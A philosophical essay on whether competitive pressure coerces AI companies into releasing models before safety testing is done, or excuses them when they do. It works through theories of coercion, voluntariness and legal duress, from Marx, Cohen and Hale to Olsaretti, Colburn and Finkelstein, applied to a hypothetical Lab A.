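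In the preface to *Capital*, Marx also said that his approach could less than any other "make the individual responsible for relations whose creature he socially remains". This would excuse owners from much of the blame for their behaviour, but only if they had almost no room to behave differently. Marx himself noted that Robert Owen had introduced a ten-hour day at his New Lanark mill, which stayed profitable. A firm with good margins, loyal customers or patient investors can resist competitive pressure for some time. Marx may be right about where an industry ends up but wrong about whether a particular owner could have held out for six months.

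Waheed Hussain, a more recent critic of markets, offered an alternative to calling them coercive. As Franklin-Hall (2025) explains in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, Hussain valued the market for coordinating production efficiently, but objected that it draws people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgment, and so may be "authoritarian". His complaint applies well to an industry in which most directors think models need more testing, yet nearly all vote to release them early. It is a reason to change how the industry makes such decisions, but it does less to excuse the directors, who did use their judgment when they voted.

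### Free to leave one at a time

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked in a 1983 essay, "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom", whether capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. He thought it does not force most of them individually, because immigrants who arrived in Britain with very little money had become shopkeepers, and other workers could do the same. But too few shops can open for most workers to escape this way at once.

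Cohen illustrated this with ten people in a locked room that contains one heavy key. Any of them could use the key to get out, but a jailer has rigged the door to open once, for one person, and then stay shut. Nobody tries to leave, and nobody would stop anyone who did. So each person is free to leave, but only as long as the others don't use the same freedom, and at least nine will remain. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. George Brenkert challenged the claim that workers are individually free, and Cohen (1985) defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* by arguing that there were more routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them.

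AI companies are in nearly the opposite situation from Cohen's prisoners, although in both cases one can leave while the rest remain. The door shuts behind the first prisoner to leave, but one lab's decision to stop building dangerous models doesn't prevent the others from stopping too. All ten labs could stop, which would end the race among them, so they are not collectively unfree in Cohen's sense. Their difficulty is that a lab achieves so little by stopping alone. A worker who opens a shop has what she wanted even if the rest of her class has not moved, whereas a lab that stops because it fears the technology has much less of what it wanted until the others stop too.

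Cohen's room is a better model of leaving the race without going bankrupt. A lab could give up frontier development and support itself by selling specialised software or testing other companies' models. There might be enough such business for two labs but not for ten. Each lab would then be free to leave only while most of the others stayed in the race.

The law might also limit labs' options. Amodei says that some coordination between companies is "legally challenging", which suggests that labs might not be able to promise one another that they will stop, even if each could stop separately. Governments would have created this obstacle and could remove it.

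Even where Cohen's argument applies, it lets the labs complain about their industry but does not excuse any one of them. The ten prisoners can fairly protest to the jailer that they could not all leave. But one prisoner cannot justify staying on those grounds, because the other nine were not trying to leave. She would have to say that the key was too heavy for her. Similarly, Lab A would have to show what it would have lost by stopping.

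### Who does the pressing

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale thought that markets were full of coercion, most of it legal. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property only stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that the government does far more, because the law forbids people to touch what others own, even peacefully.

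Property law forbids people to use what others own, but an owner can lift the ban for a price. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying release from a legal duty not to eat them. The law forbids a worker without property to eat any of the food in the community unless its owner agrees, though no law forbids him to eat in general. He can't grow his own food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines. So he takes a job, and Hale concluded that the law of property had coerced him into it.

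Hale applied the same reasoning to everybody else. Workers coerce their employer when they get higher wages by threatening to leave, and customers coerce a seller by holding on to their cash. He thought each person's income depends on how much power they have to coerce others. He did not mean this as an indictment of markets, and wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

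If Hale is right, competition does involve coercion of Lab A, but the labs are blaming the wrong people for it. When A releases early to keep its customers, it gives in to the customers, who can take their money elsewhere because B offers an alternative. Engineers who might resign and investors who might withdraw have the same sort of power over A. B does not, because A is not obeying B's wishes. Hale reserved the word "coercion" for the influence of one human will on another. He contrasted this with the case of a slave-owner who feeds his slaves only because hungry slaves work badly, and who is subject only to "the impersonal coercion by the facts of nature".

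Hale's view implies that a lab that would pause only for a fee would be coercing whoever paid it, even if the lab fully deserved the fee. He discussed a man who takes money to stay out of a business. Most people would call this a threat only if the man had planned to enter purely to extract the payment. Hale suspected that they were really judging whether the man deserved the money, and he saw no other reason to deny that it was coercion.

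Hale's argument has become popular again among progressive legal scholars and among conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari who want to move beyond liberalism. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a post about his May paper of the same name in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that Hale's argument proves too much, because the state also enforces people's rights over their own bodies. If keeping others away from one's property is coercive, then a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it. Zwolinski regards this as close to a reductio ad absurdum.

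Hale could reply that someone who simply refuses to give up a kidney does not make the patient do anything, whereas the owners Hale describes use their right to refuse to get money or work out of people. If the potential donor did name a price, Hale could accept that this was coercive and add, as usual, that calling it coercive does not condemn it. This second reply is open to Zwolinski's objection to the theory that if coercion is everywhere, finding it does not help us decide which arrangements deserve criticism.

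Zwolinski is just as critical of libertarians who say that voluntary exchange cannot be coercive. He thinks they make this true by definition, because they count only rights violations as coercion. Serena Olsaretti has criticised libertarian accounts of voluntary choice on similar grounds. Hale had already observed in 1923 that if "coercion" covers only illegal pressure, then every legal system forbids private coercion, however harsh its laws. Zwolinski adds that these libertarians cannot explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since by their definition neither is coercive.

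### Who blocked the better option

David Zimmerman looked for an account that made no use of rights and still did not find coercion everywhere. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, began with how much is at stake. A proposal coerces only if complying would leave the recipient better off than refusing by at least some threshold amount, *n*:

u(comply and avoid the penalty) − u(refuse and suffer it) ≥ *n*

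Here *u* is how good each outcome is for the recipient. "Your money or your life" is far above the threshold, while "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" is below it, because most people would rather keep the money and retie their shoes. Zimmerman admitted he could not say exactly where the threshold lies.

Many offers would pass this test, including offers of terrible jobs to hungry people, so Zimmerman added a condition about how the recipient came to be in a weak position. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island. The next day, the kidnapper offers the man a bad job in his factory, and the man will starve if he refuses. A second factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thought that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevented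 him from looking for better work on the mainland. On this account, an offer is coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting position and the person making the offer actively keeps the recipient out of it.

This leads Zimmerman to disagree with Hayek about the oasis. He compares two dealers who charge an infected patient the same outrageous price for penicillin. The first has quietly bought up the whole supply, while the second has the only stock left after an accident destroyed everyone else's. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the first dealer coerces the patient and the second merely exploits him. The owner of the last spring, if the other one dried up naturally, is like the second dealer, so by Zimmerman's reasoning he does not coerce his buyers, though Hayek thinks he does.

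On Zimmerman's account, whether the funder coerces Lab A depends on why the lab has no other source of money. If the funder had talked other investors out of backing A and then offered to rescue it in return for an early release, the offer would be coercive. A funder that came across a lab already in trouble would be exploiting it at most. Zimmerman thought intentions might matter too, though he was unsure when. A prosecutor who brings a weak charge only to frighten someone into a plea bargain seemed to him to coerce, while one who brings a strong charge and later thinks of offering a bargain did not.

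Competition complicates the account. In a perfectly competitive labour market every employer offers the same wage, so a worker who never received one of those offers would face the same choice. A single offer can look coercive only when compared with a world in which nobody made offers of that type. Similarly, if ten investors insist on an early release, removing one does not help Lab A, but A might have its six months if none of them insisted.

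But someone must still have prevented that better situation, and Zimmerman thought preventing it usually takes collective action. His examples include employers who break unions and employers who resist safety regulations. The second example seems highly relevant to AI. Suppose a law could require every lab to test for six months, so that A could finish its tests without losing customers to a quicker rival. Companies that lobby against the law help keep A out of the situation it would prefer. A's rivals among them make it no offer, so they do not meet Zimmerman's definition. An investor who fought the law and then offered A money for an early release might well meet it.

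This is a better argument for A than a rival's launch alone provides, but it depends on whether the law was feasible and on what A did. Feasibility is doubtful if most of A's competitors are in countries that would not adopt the law. If A also lobbied against the law, it helped to block something that would have relieved the pressure on it.

Zimmerman also separated coercion from blame. If one person lies and another kills under the same threat, he would say that the threat coerced them both, but that the killer had a much stronger obligation to resist. Under Wertheimer's test, which depends on whether the victim was entitled to give in, probably only the liar was coerced.

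### How much the coercion matters

Zwolinski agrees with Hale that the definition of coercion should not contain a moral judgment. He accepts that property is coercive in this descriptive sense, because it restricts people's options and the state enforces those restrictions. He argues that this coercion matters less morally when people have good alternatives, their vital interests are safe, and power is dispersed. Company towns and labour markets with a single employer do badly by these standards, while a competitive market with a decent safety net generally does well.

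A commenter on the post objected that Zwolinski's definition appears to require institutional power, and that a bandit coerces people without it. Lab B's threat of sabotage raises the same difficulty. B is the clearest coercer in the four cases, but the definition would have to be widened to cover B unless the lab were acting for a government.

The kidney case is also a problem for Zwolinski's own proposal. If property rights are coercive because the state enforces them, so are rights over one's body, as he argued against Hale. The dying patient has a vital interest at stake and may have no alternative donor, so two of the three factors suggest that the refusal is seriously coercive. Most people would say that this hardly matters, because of what the donor would have to give up. The grading therefore seems to need a fourth factor, which is how much the person who refuses would have to give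 up by agreeing. This factor would also count against Lab A, because its customers would have to go without a better product and B would have to delay its launch so that A could take its time testing.

Suppose Lab A has enough cash for two years. It has several alternatives to releasing a model untested. It can finish the tests and accept lower sales, give the model to a small group of customers first, rely on revenue from its older models, or look for more patient investors. Each option has drawbacks, but OpenAI's partial pause suggests that a large lab can slow down somewhat and survive. A small lab that must repay a loan in March has fewer choices.

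A seems to have no vital interests, since a company doesn't need food, shelter or medical care. Its employees do, but skilled engineers are unlikely to go hungry if it fails. Members of the public, who are not the ones complaining of pressure, are the most likely to have vital interests at stake, because an untested model could injure them.

A's best argument is about power. Even a rich lab may rent all its computing capacity from one company, which may also be its largest investor. If that company asks for an early release, A could be almost as dependent on it as the inhabitants of a company town are on their employer. But this is a complaint about a powerful supplier, and A could make the same complaint even if it had no rivals.

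When the complaint is about competition itself, dispersed power works against the lab. Zwolinski favours markets with many firms because a worker or customer can leave a bad one. Each new AI company gives customers another alternative, which makes any coercion of them matter less, but it also makes a six-month delay more damaging to Lab A. A monopolist could test its model for as long as it liked. Formal models would have to settle whether additional rivals make a race more dangerous overall, but Zwolinski's factors were plainly not designed to assess the pressure on a seller from having many competitors.

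Governments fit these theories less well than companies do. A state under strategic pressure has no customers to lose to a rival, and nobody's property rights keep it competing. The Staffordshire potters could ask Parliament to bind all of them at once, as they did, but the United States and China have no such authority above them and would have to bind themselves.

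## Forced choices when nobody does the forcing

A captain who throws his cargo overboard to keep his ship afloat in a storm will say afterwards that he had to, although no one demanded it. Few people would disagree, but psychologists have built experiments around his case. If he is right, a company under competitive pressure might also be able to say it had to act as it did, and it would matter much less that its rivals never threatened it.

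In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discussed a man who throws goods overboard in a storm and a man whom a tyrant orders to do something base while holding his parents and children hostage. He treated the two cases alike, although only the tyrant demands anything. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, he wrote, but any sensible man does it to save himself and his crew. He called such actions "mixed" and thought them closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the man moves his own limbs and does what is worth choosing at the time. He considered an action compulsory only if the agent contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries him off.

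Aristotle could therefore still praise or blame people for what they did under pressure. He thought they deserve praise for enduring something painful or shameful for a great purpose, blame for enduring it for a trivial one, and pardon if the pressure is more than anyone could withstand. But he thought there may be acts that nothing can force us to do, and he found it absurd that Alcmaeon, in Euripides, was "forced" to kill his mother. He also refused to count attractions as compulsion, since that would make everything anyone does compulsory, so on his view a lab that hurries because it wants to be first is still responsible for hurrying.

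### No acceptable alternative

Aristotle left it unclear when a person counts as having had to do something. In her 2004 book on the free market, Serena Olsaretti proposed that a choice is non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if someone makes it "because there is no acceptable alternative to it" (quoted in Hirose, *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*). This definition doesn't require anyone to do the forcing. Olsaretti thinks that a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who takes any wage to escape severe hardship both choose non-voluntarily, because neither has an acceptable alternative.

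For Olsaretti, whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, which she suggests should be well-being, and not on the chooser's opinion. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, gives the example of a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. If his opinion were the standard, he would be drinking champagne non-voluntarily and would not be responsible for it. Olsaretti does not fully explain what makes an option unacceptable, but going without food, water or shelter would qualify.

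The word "because" also matters. Someone whose only alternative is starvation still works voluntarily if they would have taken the same job anyway.

Olsaretti separates voluntariness from freedom, which for her means that nothing prevents a person from acting. Daisy wants to leave her city, which is surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her, but she would die on the way. She is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city is surrounded by a fence she could never get through, but she is happy there and does not want to leave. She is unfree but stays voluntarily.

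In *The free market, force and choice*, Olsaretti (2004) argues against libertarians, who tend to infer that a worker chooses voluntarily if his employer has respected all his rights. She replies that being free to choose is not enough to make a choice voluntary, and that some choices should concern us even though nobody coerced them. Lab A could use this argument without accusing its rivals of anything. A is still free to finish its tests when it has a careful rival, much as Daisy is free to go despite the desert. But A would have to show that its alternatives are close to as bad as hers.

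### Beliefs and moral reasons

Colburn accepts Olsaretti's definition but develops it in two ways. First, he points out that voluntariness depends on what people believe about their options. Hilda, a bank manager, opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily, even though the gun is empty and she therefore has an acceptable alternative. Grace, at another bank, has heard about this and assumes her robber's gun is empty too. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, so she acts voluntarily, even though the gun is loaded and she has no acceptable alternative.

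A choice can therefore be non-voluntary because the chooser is mistaken about the facts, but not because they are mistaken about which alternatives are acceptable. If A's directors wrongly believe that a delay would leave their staff destitute, they are like Hilda. If they correctly believe that a delay would make them lose first place, but consider second place unbearable, they are like the champagne drinker.

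Henden's *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent* applies the definition to heroin addicts who join a trial that offers free heroin. Even if they can resist the drug, they may enrol only because they believe they have no acceptable alternative, and Henden would then call their consent non-voluntary. An addict who learned that she could abstain could then join the same trial voluntarily. Similarly, if an adviser convinced A's board that A could survive the delay, an early release would become voluntary even though the market had not changed.

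Colburn's second amendment is to count only serious harm to the chooser. Suppose a strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond and jumps in because doing anything else would be morally unacceptable. If moral unacceptability counted, the rescue would be non-voluntary, and the swimmer would be neither responsible for it nor worthy of praise. Colburn thinks this is wrong. A moral demand alone does not threaten the swimmer with harm, unlike the prospect of dying of thirst, which can force a choice.

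This amendment has an awkward consequence. Suppose Carlos takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he will otherwise starve. His choice is non-voluntary. Now suppose he could also grow coca for the drug trade in safe conditions, but refuses because he thinks it is wrong. Colburn has to say that Carlos now takes the pesticide job voluntarily, since he had an alternative that would not have harmed him. Colburn accepts this, partly because Carlos deserves praise for refusing to grow coca.

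In a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti (2008) agreed with Colburn about beliefs but argued that the moral character of an option can affect whether a choice is voluntary. This seems more plausible for Carlos, since a job offer from a drug trafficker doesn't seem to make his farm work voluntary. But his case is a poor model for Lab A, because he takes the danger on himself to avoid harming others, while a lab that skips its tests endangers others to avoid a loss of its own. If the moral character of options matters, it counts against the early release as well as against the alternatives.

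### Doubts about the test

The test is hard to apply when motives are mixed. Olsaretti suggests asking whether the person would have made the same choice given an acceptable alternative. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, objects that the answer depends on which alternative we imagine. A might turn down a modest loan and release early anyway, but wait if somebody offered to compensate it for every lost sale. One could reply that we should imagine the least generous alternative that is still acceptable. If A would turn down even that alternative, it is not releasing early because it lacks an acceptable one.

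This reply assumes a line between acceptable and unacceptable options. The economist de Jasay denies this in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. He thinks options range from very sweet to very bitter with no break between them, and that calling needs "basic" does not make them objective. He is right that any exact line would be arbitrary, but a vague line can still have clear cases on either side, such as dying of thirst on the unacceptable side and a smaller bonus on the acceptable one.

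Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, has a more practical objection. Olsaretti argued that libertarians who care about voluntary choice should support regulation and a safety net, so that everyone has acceptable options. Bornschein replies that libertarians could adopt her definition of voluntary choice and still reject taxes as coercive. They would, however, have to stop enforcing any contract that someone signed for lack of an acceptable alternative. Most contracts of the very poor, even with one another, would then be unenforceable, which would make it harder for them to escape poverty. A desperate lab would have the same problem, because no investor would rescue it if its desperation made the agreement unenforceable.

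Olsaretti answers this in a later paper, which Bornschein quotes. If you are lost in a desert and a stranger lets you follow her out, you have no acceptable alternative, but she does you no injustice. If she will lead you out only after you agree to work for her for ten years at subsistence wages, she does you an injustice, because she has intentionally and avoidably contributed to your being forced. Bornschein doubts this, since it is being lost that forces you. But even if Olsaretti is right, the complaint is against someone who sets terms, so A might be able to make it against the funder but not against the careful rival.

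### Coercion as a wrong and coercion as a bad

Part of the disagreement about forced choices may come from the word "coercion" itself. Garnett (2018) argues in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* that the word stands for two overlapping concepts. One is a kind of wrong, for which Garnett accepts a moral test much like Wertheimer's. The other covers something bad in a person's life, having to serve somebody else's purposes.

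In one of Garnett's cases, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, because he sees no other source of income. Garnett does not think this is coercion in the sense of a wrong, because the buyer did not make the man poor and owes him no money. But he does think it is coercion in the sense of a bad, because the man has no choice but to do what the buyer wants. The reverse is true when a corrupt customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie, which would cost $110 to replace, unless the traveller pays a $100 bribe. The official wrongs the traveller, but the traveller could easily refuse.

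Garnett holds that coercion, even in the sense of a bad, requires another person's will, so a desperate situation alone would not show that Lab A was coerced. The victim must believe that only one course will avert something sufficiently bad, and someone with different motives must have acted to get the victim to take it, either by making that belief true or by deceiving them. The careful rival has not tried to get A to release anything. Garnett also notes that fallen trees, poor health and "the innocent preferences of others" can restrict our options without coercing us. A's customers, who would rather have a good model now than in six months, seem to have innocent preferences of this kind.

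Garnett thinks that being forced into something by hard circumstances is bad in itself, even if nobody does the forcing. Munger, an economist, would call some such circumstances coercive, because they leave one party with much less bargaining power than the other. Whether we say A is forced or coerced, A's position has to be bad enough for the word to apply, and being in a bad position is different from being wronged.

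### What Lab A could do instead

In the case of the careful rival, A has at least four alternatives to an early release. The table shows separately what the company, its staff and the public might lose under each alternative.

| Alternative | Company | Staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the tests and grow more slowly | Loses sales, and some customers for good | Own less valuable shares | Waits six months for A's model, but can use B's |
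| Become a smaller company | Loses revenue and rank | Some lose their jobs | Has a weaker competitor to B |
| Merge with another lab | Loses its independence | Some lose their jobs, and the rest get new managers | Has one lab fewer to choose from |
| Leave the frontier | Gives up its main ambition | Some have to change their field or employer | Loses A's frontier research |

The company's losses count least, since a company has no well-being of its own. Even bankruptcy, which is worse than anything in the table, matters on Olsaretti's test only for its effect on people.

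The directors who vote on the release might lose status and a great deal of money, but they would still have somewhere to live and enough to eat. Colburn thinks an option is unacceptable only if the loss it involves is so severe that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear it. He adds that an option does not become unacceptable just because another is far better. Much of what labs fear is comparative in this way, such as being the fifth-largest AI company instead of the largest.

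Losses to staff can count, because Colburn includes harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own, and a director may well feel that way about her colleagues. Most of them could find other work, but a few might face much worse. An engineer might have to leave the country if she lost her job, or an employee's child might depend on the company's insurance for medical treatment. If the only alternative to releasing the model were bankruptcy, and the board released it solely to protect these people, its choice might be non-voluntary. But the board would first have to rule out other ways of protecting them, such as setting money aside or merging with a lab that would keep them on. Researchers could check company records to find out how often labs face losses on this scale.

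A director might say that she treats the whole public's well-being as her own. Colburn could not accept this and keep his distinction between moral reasons and harm to the chooser, because the swimmer could say the same about the baby's well-being. Olsaretti's broader standard might let harm to the public count, but this would not help A's case against a careful rival, because the public can use B's tested model while it waits. The standard would help A more against a reckless rival, if A could show that holding back would leave people in greater danger.

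The claim is harder to sustain when the danger is long-term. Colburn considers a heavy drinker who gives up because drinking will eventually kill him. He thinks the decision is voluntary, since one more drink probably would not kill him. A lab may likewise believe that falling behind year after year would finish it, but it is now deciding only whether to take six months over one model. Unless that delay would itself be ruinous, the long-term forecast does not make the release non-voluntary.

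A may also have removed some of its alternatives itself, by borrowing money that it must repay before the tests are finished. Aristotle compared people who ruin their own health to someone who has thrown a stone and can't get it back, though it was in their power not to throw it. Colburn would judge the loan and the release separately, so the release could be non-voluntary and A could still be to blame for the loan.

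Colburn counts a choice as non-voluntary only if the chooser's sole reason for it is to avoid serious harm to themselves. On this view, if a lab believes the world needs it at the frontier and would have released its model for that reason anyway, it acted voluntarily, however much it also stood to lose. The lab can still argue that the release was right, but the more sincerely it believes the world needs it, the weaker its claim that it was forced.

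Governments have a better case than companies in one respect. A government is supposed to treat its citizens' well-being as its own concern, and citizens could lose their homes or lives if their country were defeated in a war. Strategic pressure can therefore involve losses that plainly count on Olsaretti's test, unlike lost market share. But a government would still have to believe that this delay would lead to such a loss, and a rival state's careful research programme gives it little reason to believe that.

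### What a forced choice would show

Hyams distinguishes being to blame for an outcome from being "substantively responsible" for it. People are substantively responsible when their own choice weakens their claim to help with the resulting losses. Olsaretti designed her test for substantive responsibility. If A had signed a ruinous agreement because it had no acceptable alternative, she could say that its owners and staff should not have to bear all the losses, though A might still be to blame for harm to the public.

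Colburn would draw a stronger conclusion. He finds the distinction between the two kinds of responsibility obscure, and he thinks that people who act non-voluntarily deserve neither praise nor blame. This seems too generous when the victims are third parties. If Carlos had poisoned a village's water to avoid starving, most people would blame him at least a little, and Aristotle might have put him with Alcmaeon. Even if A acted voluntarily, it might not be fully to blame, because Colburn allows for other excuses, and the reasons for excusing people under duress may provide one.

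Colburn also imagines that the swimmer ruins his watch while saving the baby. The swimmer deserves praise for the rescue, and arguably compensation for the watch. One explanation is that he had no acceptable alternative and so should not have to bear the loss. Colburn suggests a simpler explanation, that we ought to compensate people for losses they suffer by doing what morality requires. If he is right, a lab that finishes its tests and loses customers to a quicker rival may have a claim to compensation without having to show that anybody forced it to act.

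## Why duress excuses, and whether the reasons reach competition

Lawyers mostly agree about when duress excuses a crime, but they disagree about why. In *Duress*, the legal philosopher Finkelstein lists the conditions that American courts usually impose. Defendants must have faced an unlawful threat of imminent death or serious injury, with no reasonable way to escape it, and must not have put themselves in a situation where they could expect such threats. A company that fears losing customers doesn't come close to meeting these conditions. But the reasons for excusing duress may cover more cases than the conditions do. If the reason for excusing a coerced getaway driver also applies to Lab A, then A could have a moral excuse for releasing its model early, even if no court would accept it.

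Some of these reasons might apply only when the pressure comes from another person, which would rule out the silent rivals, since they threaten nobody. Others might apply whatever the source, but only when someone risks death or serious injury rather than the loss of money, market share or strategic position.

Katz's encyclopedia entry *Excuse* compares two cases that differ only in the source of the threat. In the first, an escaped prisoner forces a driver at gunpoint to speed down a narrow mountain road, and will shoot him if he stops for a drunk lying in the way. In the second, a driver is alone on the same road, but his brakes have failed and he would go over the edge if he swerved. Each driver runs over the drunk to save his own life. Katz thinks the first might well have a defence of duress to a murder charge, while the second almost certainly would not. Most explanations of why duress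 excuses don't support treating the two drivers differently.

### Loss of control

Judges often say that a threat takes away the defendant's control. In *R v Hudson* (1971), the English Court of Appeal spoke of threats by which "the will of the accused has been overborne", so that the offence was no longer a voluntary act. If that is why duress excuses, the source of the fear can't matter, because a flood can terrify someone as much as a gunman can.

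Finkelstein agrees that the source would not matter on this theory, but she rejects the theory. Someone who robs a bank to save his life may plan the robbery carefully, and the person who threatened him was counting on his ability to reason. Soldiers can learn to resist torture, but nobody can learn to resist an epileptic seizure. Panic also does not always excuse. Finkelstein imagines a man who panics about losing his new sports car and robs a bank, and she doubts that the law should excuse him. A board that panicked about revenue would be in much the same position, and most boards decide on a release over weeks of meetings, without panicking.

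George Fletcher, an American criminal-law scholar, argued that people under duress do act involuntarily, though in a moral rather than a physical sense. As Finkelstein reports, he thought whether an act is involuntary in this sense depends partly on how the harm done compares with the harm avoided. Nobody can claim that the threat of a broken finger forced him to destroy the world. But someone who kills to avoid being mutilated may have an excuse, even though the death is worse than the mutilation. Finkelstein replies that Fletcher has shown whom we blame, not who acted involuntarily.

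She seems right about the word, but Fletcher's comparison is useful without it. The comparison doesn't depend on where the threat comes from, since a falling rock can break a finger too. It also lets financial losses count to some extent. If the skipped tests would at worst have revealed that A's model gives poor tax advice, a serious loss of business might partly excuse A. If they might have revealed that the model helps people make biological weapons, A is closer to the man with the broken finger.

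### A fair chance to obey

On another view, duress excuses because it is unfair to punish people who had no fair opportunity to obey the law. H. L. A. Hart made fair opportunity central to his theory of punishment, and Joshua Dressler applied the idea to duress. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, similarly says in a passage Katz quotes that it would be unfair to punish a defendant if judges could not affirm that they would have managed to obey the law themselves.

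The driver with no brakes has as little opportunity to spare the drunk as the driver with a gun at his head, so this reason doesn't depend on the source either. It does depend on how bad the alternative is. Most judges could probably say they would have finished the safety tests and accepted lower sales. They might hesitate if finishing the tests meant an employee's child would lose life-saving treatment.

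Thomas Hobbes argued that duress excuses because punishment cannot deter someone in fear of immediate death, who will die now if he refuses and later if he commits the crime. Katz and Finkelstein both answer that a severe enough penalty might still deter him. Even if Hobbes was right about mortal fear, his argument doesn't apply to competition, because a regulator can make an early release unprofitable. If A expected to gain $500 million by skipping its tests, a likely fine of $1 billion would give it a good reason to finish them.

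### Character and role

An excuse might instead work by showing that a wrongful act does not reflect badly on the person who did it. On one version of this view, acting out of character is an excuse. Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, objects that a cowardly act still reflects cowardice in the person who does it, even if it is their first. By the same reasoning, a lab cannot excuse a reckless release by pointing to ten careful ones.

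Finkelstein has a better version. She thinks duress excuses because the act comes from dispositions we want people to have, such as loyalty to family and concern for their own survival. Because we have encouraged these dispositions, we can't expect people to abandon them in a rare emergency. A mother who steals a boat to save her child shows the same love whether the child is in danger from a flood or a kidnapper.

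We admire ambition and loyalty to a company, as a founder might point out, but only within limits, and Finkelstein sees no need to make allowances for someone who would sacrifice a life to save a possession. Her argument also concerns emergencies that good people rarely meet, whereas companies compete every day. If ambition regularly leads a company to endanger strangers, it is hard to describe the danger as an isolated failure of a good trait.

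Gardner himself thinks people have an excuse if they lived up to what we may properly demand of someone in their position. He imagines a nervous young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is reaching for a gun and shoots her. Nobody has threatened him, but he may still have an excuse if he was as level-headed as a soldier of his rank and training should be. Saying that he has always panicked easily would not help him, because it would only show that he is unfit to be a soldier.

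Gardner mentions company directors among the people for whom the law sets standards of character. Coping with competition is a normal part of a director's job, just as coping with danger is part of a soldier's. A director who can't lose customers for six months without cutting the safety tests may therefore be unfit to run a company that builds dangerous technology. But we don't expect directors to stand up to gunmen, so if the saboteur threatened to kill A's engineers, that could excuse conduct by the board that falling sales would not.

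### Whether the blame passes to the threatener

Only one of the main reasons for excusing duress clearly requires a threatener. According to Katz, the Model Penal Code's drafters thought that when a person makes the threat, the law can excuse the defendant and prosecute the threatener instead. If the danger is natural, excusing the defendant leaves nobody to prosecute.

Katz notes the objection that having someone else to punish doesn't show that the defendant deserves to escape punishment. One person's blame doesn't reduce another's. The escaped prisoner is to blame for the drunk's death whether or not the driver is too. Similarly, a funder that insists on an early release may also be to blame for any harm the model does, but this doesn't make A any less to blame.

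Even if blame did pass to threateners, A could not pass any to the careful rival, which has done nothing wrong. The reckless rival is to blame for the risks of its own model, but it did not ask A to add to them. The drafters' worry would also be more serious in a race than on the mountain road, since every lab could cite pressure from the others as an excuse.

German law doesn't make this distinction. Section 35 of its criminal code, which Finkelstein quotes, excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent "a present danger to the life, limb or liberty" of themselves or someone close to them. The excuse doesn't apply to people whom we can fairly expect to bear the danger, for example because they caused it or have a special duty. The section covers floods and failed brakes as well as gunmen, but it doesn't mention money.

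### Why lost business does not count

American sentencing rules drew a similar line and addressed business directly. From 1987, a guideline let federal judges shorten a sentence when pressure on the defendant fell short of a full defence. According to the text from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013), the pressure ordinarily had to involve physical injury, substantial property damage or something similar, resulting from a third party's unlawful act "or from a natural emergency". The guideline excluded "personal financial difficulties and economic pressures upon a trade or business". A federal appeals court, in a ruling on FindLaw, called economic hardship and financial distress forbidden grounds. The Commission removed such reductions from the guidelines in November 2025 to simplify sentencing, as its *Episode 36* (2025) explains.

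For almost four decades, a defendant could cite a storm in their favour but not competition, even when asking only for a shorter sentence. The rule treated storms and criminals alike, so the lack of a person making threats can't be why it excluded competition.

The rule is harder to explain by the size of the loss. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, sees no obvious reason for counting property damage but not financial hardship, however severe. He also asks why a credible threat to destroy someone's livelihood should never support a defence of duress. Under the guideline, a judge could have taken account of the saboteur's threat to A's data centre, but not of A's losing the same amount to a careful rival.

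One possible explanation is that businesses are under economic pressure nearly all the time, so counting it would reduce the sentence for a large share of business crime. Another is that A owns its data centre but never owned its customers. If the second explanation is right, it still matters whether the loss came about through fair dealing, so the source of the loss matters in that one way. The guideline is good evidence that the distinction between people and nature matters little, but it doesn't show that the kind of loss is all that matters.

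Ordinary cases show more clearly that the kind of loss matters. Katz says that a man who robs a bank because he would otherwise lose his house to his mortgage lender has no defence of duress, since the lender is acting lawfully. But he would hardly have a better defence if he robbed the bank to pay for flood defences, where no lender is involved. If he broke into a shop to get a rope to save his daughter from drowning in the flood, almost everyone would excuse him. The flood is the source of the threat in both of these cases, and the verdict changes because he stands to lose a child rather than a house.

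### When the fear is that people will die

A lab may fear something much worse than lost sales. Suppose A's researchers study the reckless rival's system and sincerely conclude that it could help someone start an epidemic that might harm them and their families. They fear a loss of the right kind, and on most of these theories it makes no difference that B has threatened nobody. Their fear might excuse them even if they were wrong. In a later paper, Gardner says that duress excuses people only to the extent that they acted in reasonable fear, and a reasonable fear can be mistaken.

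This is the best case for extending the excuse to a race, but A has to show that releasing its own model early would reduce the danger. If B's system is available to terrorists, it will remain available after A's launch. A would have a stronger argument if its model could detect or block attacks that used B's. Even then, A could give the model only to hospitals and security agencies while it finished the tests.

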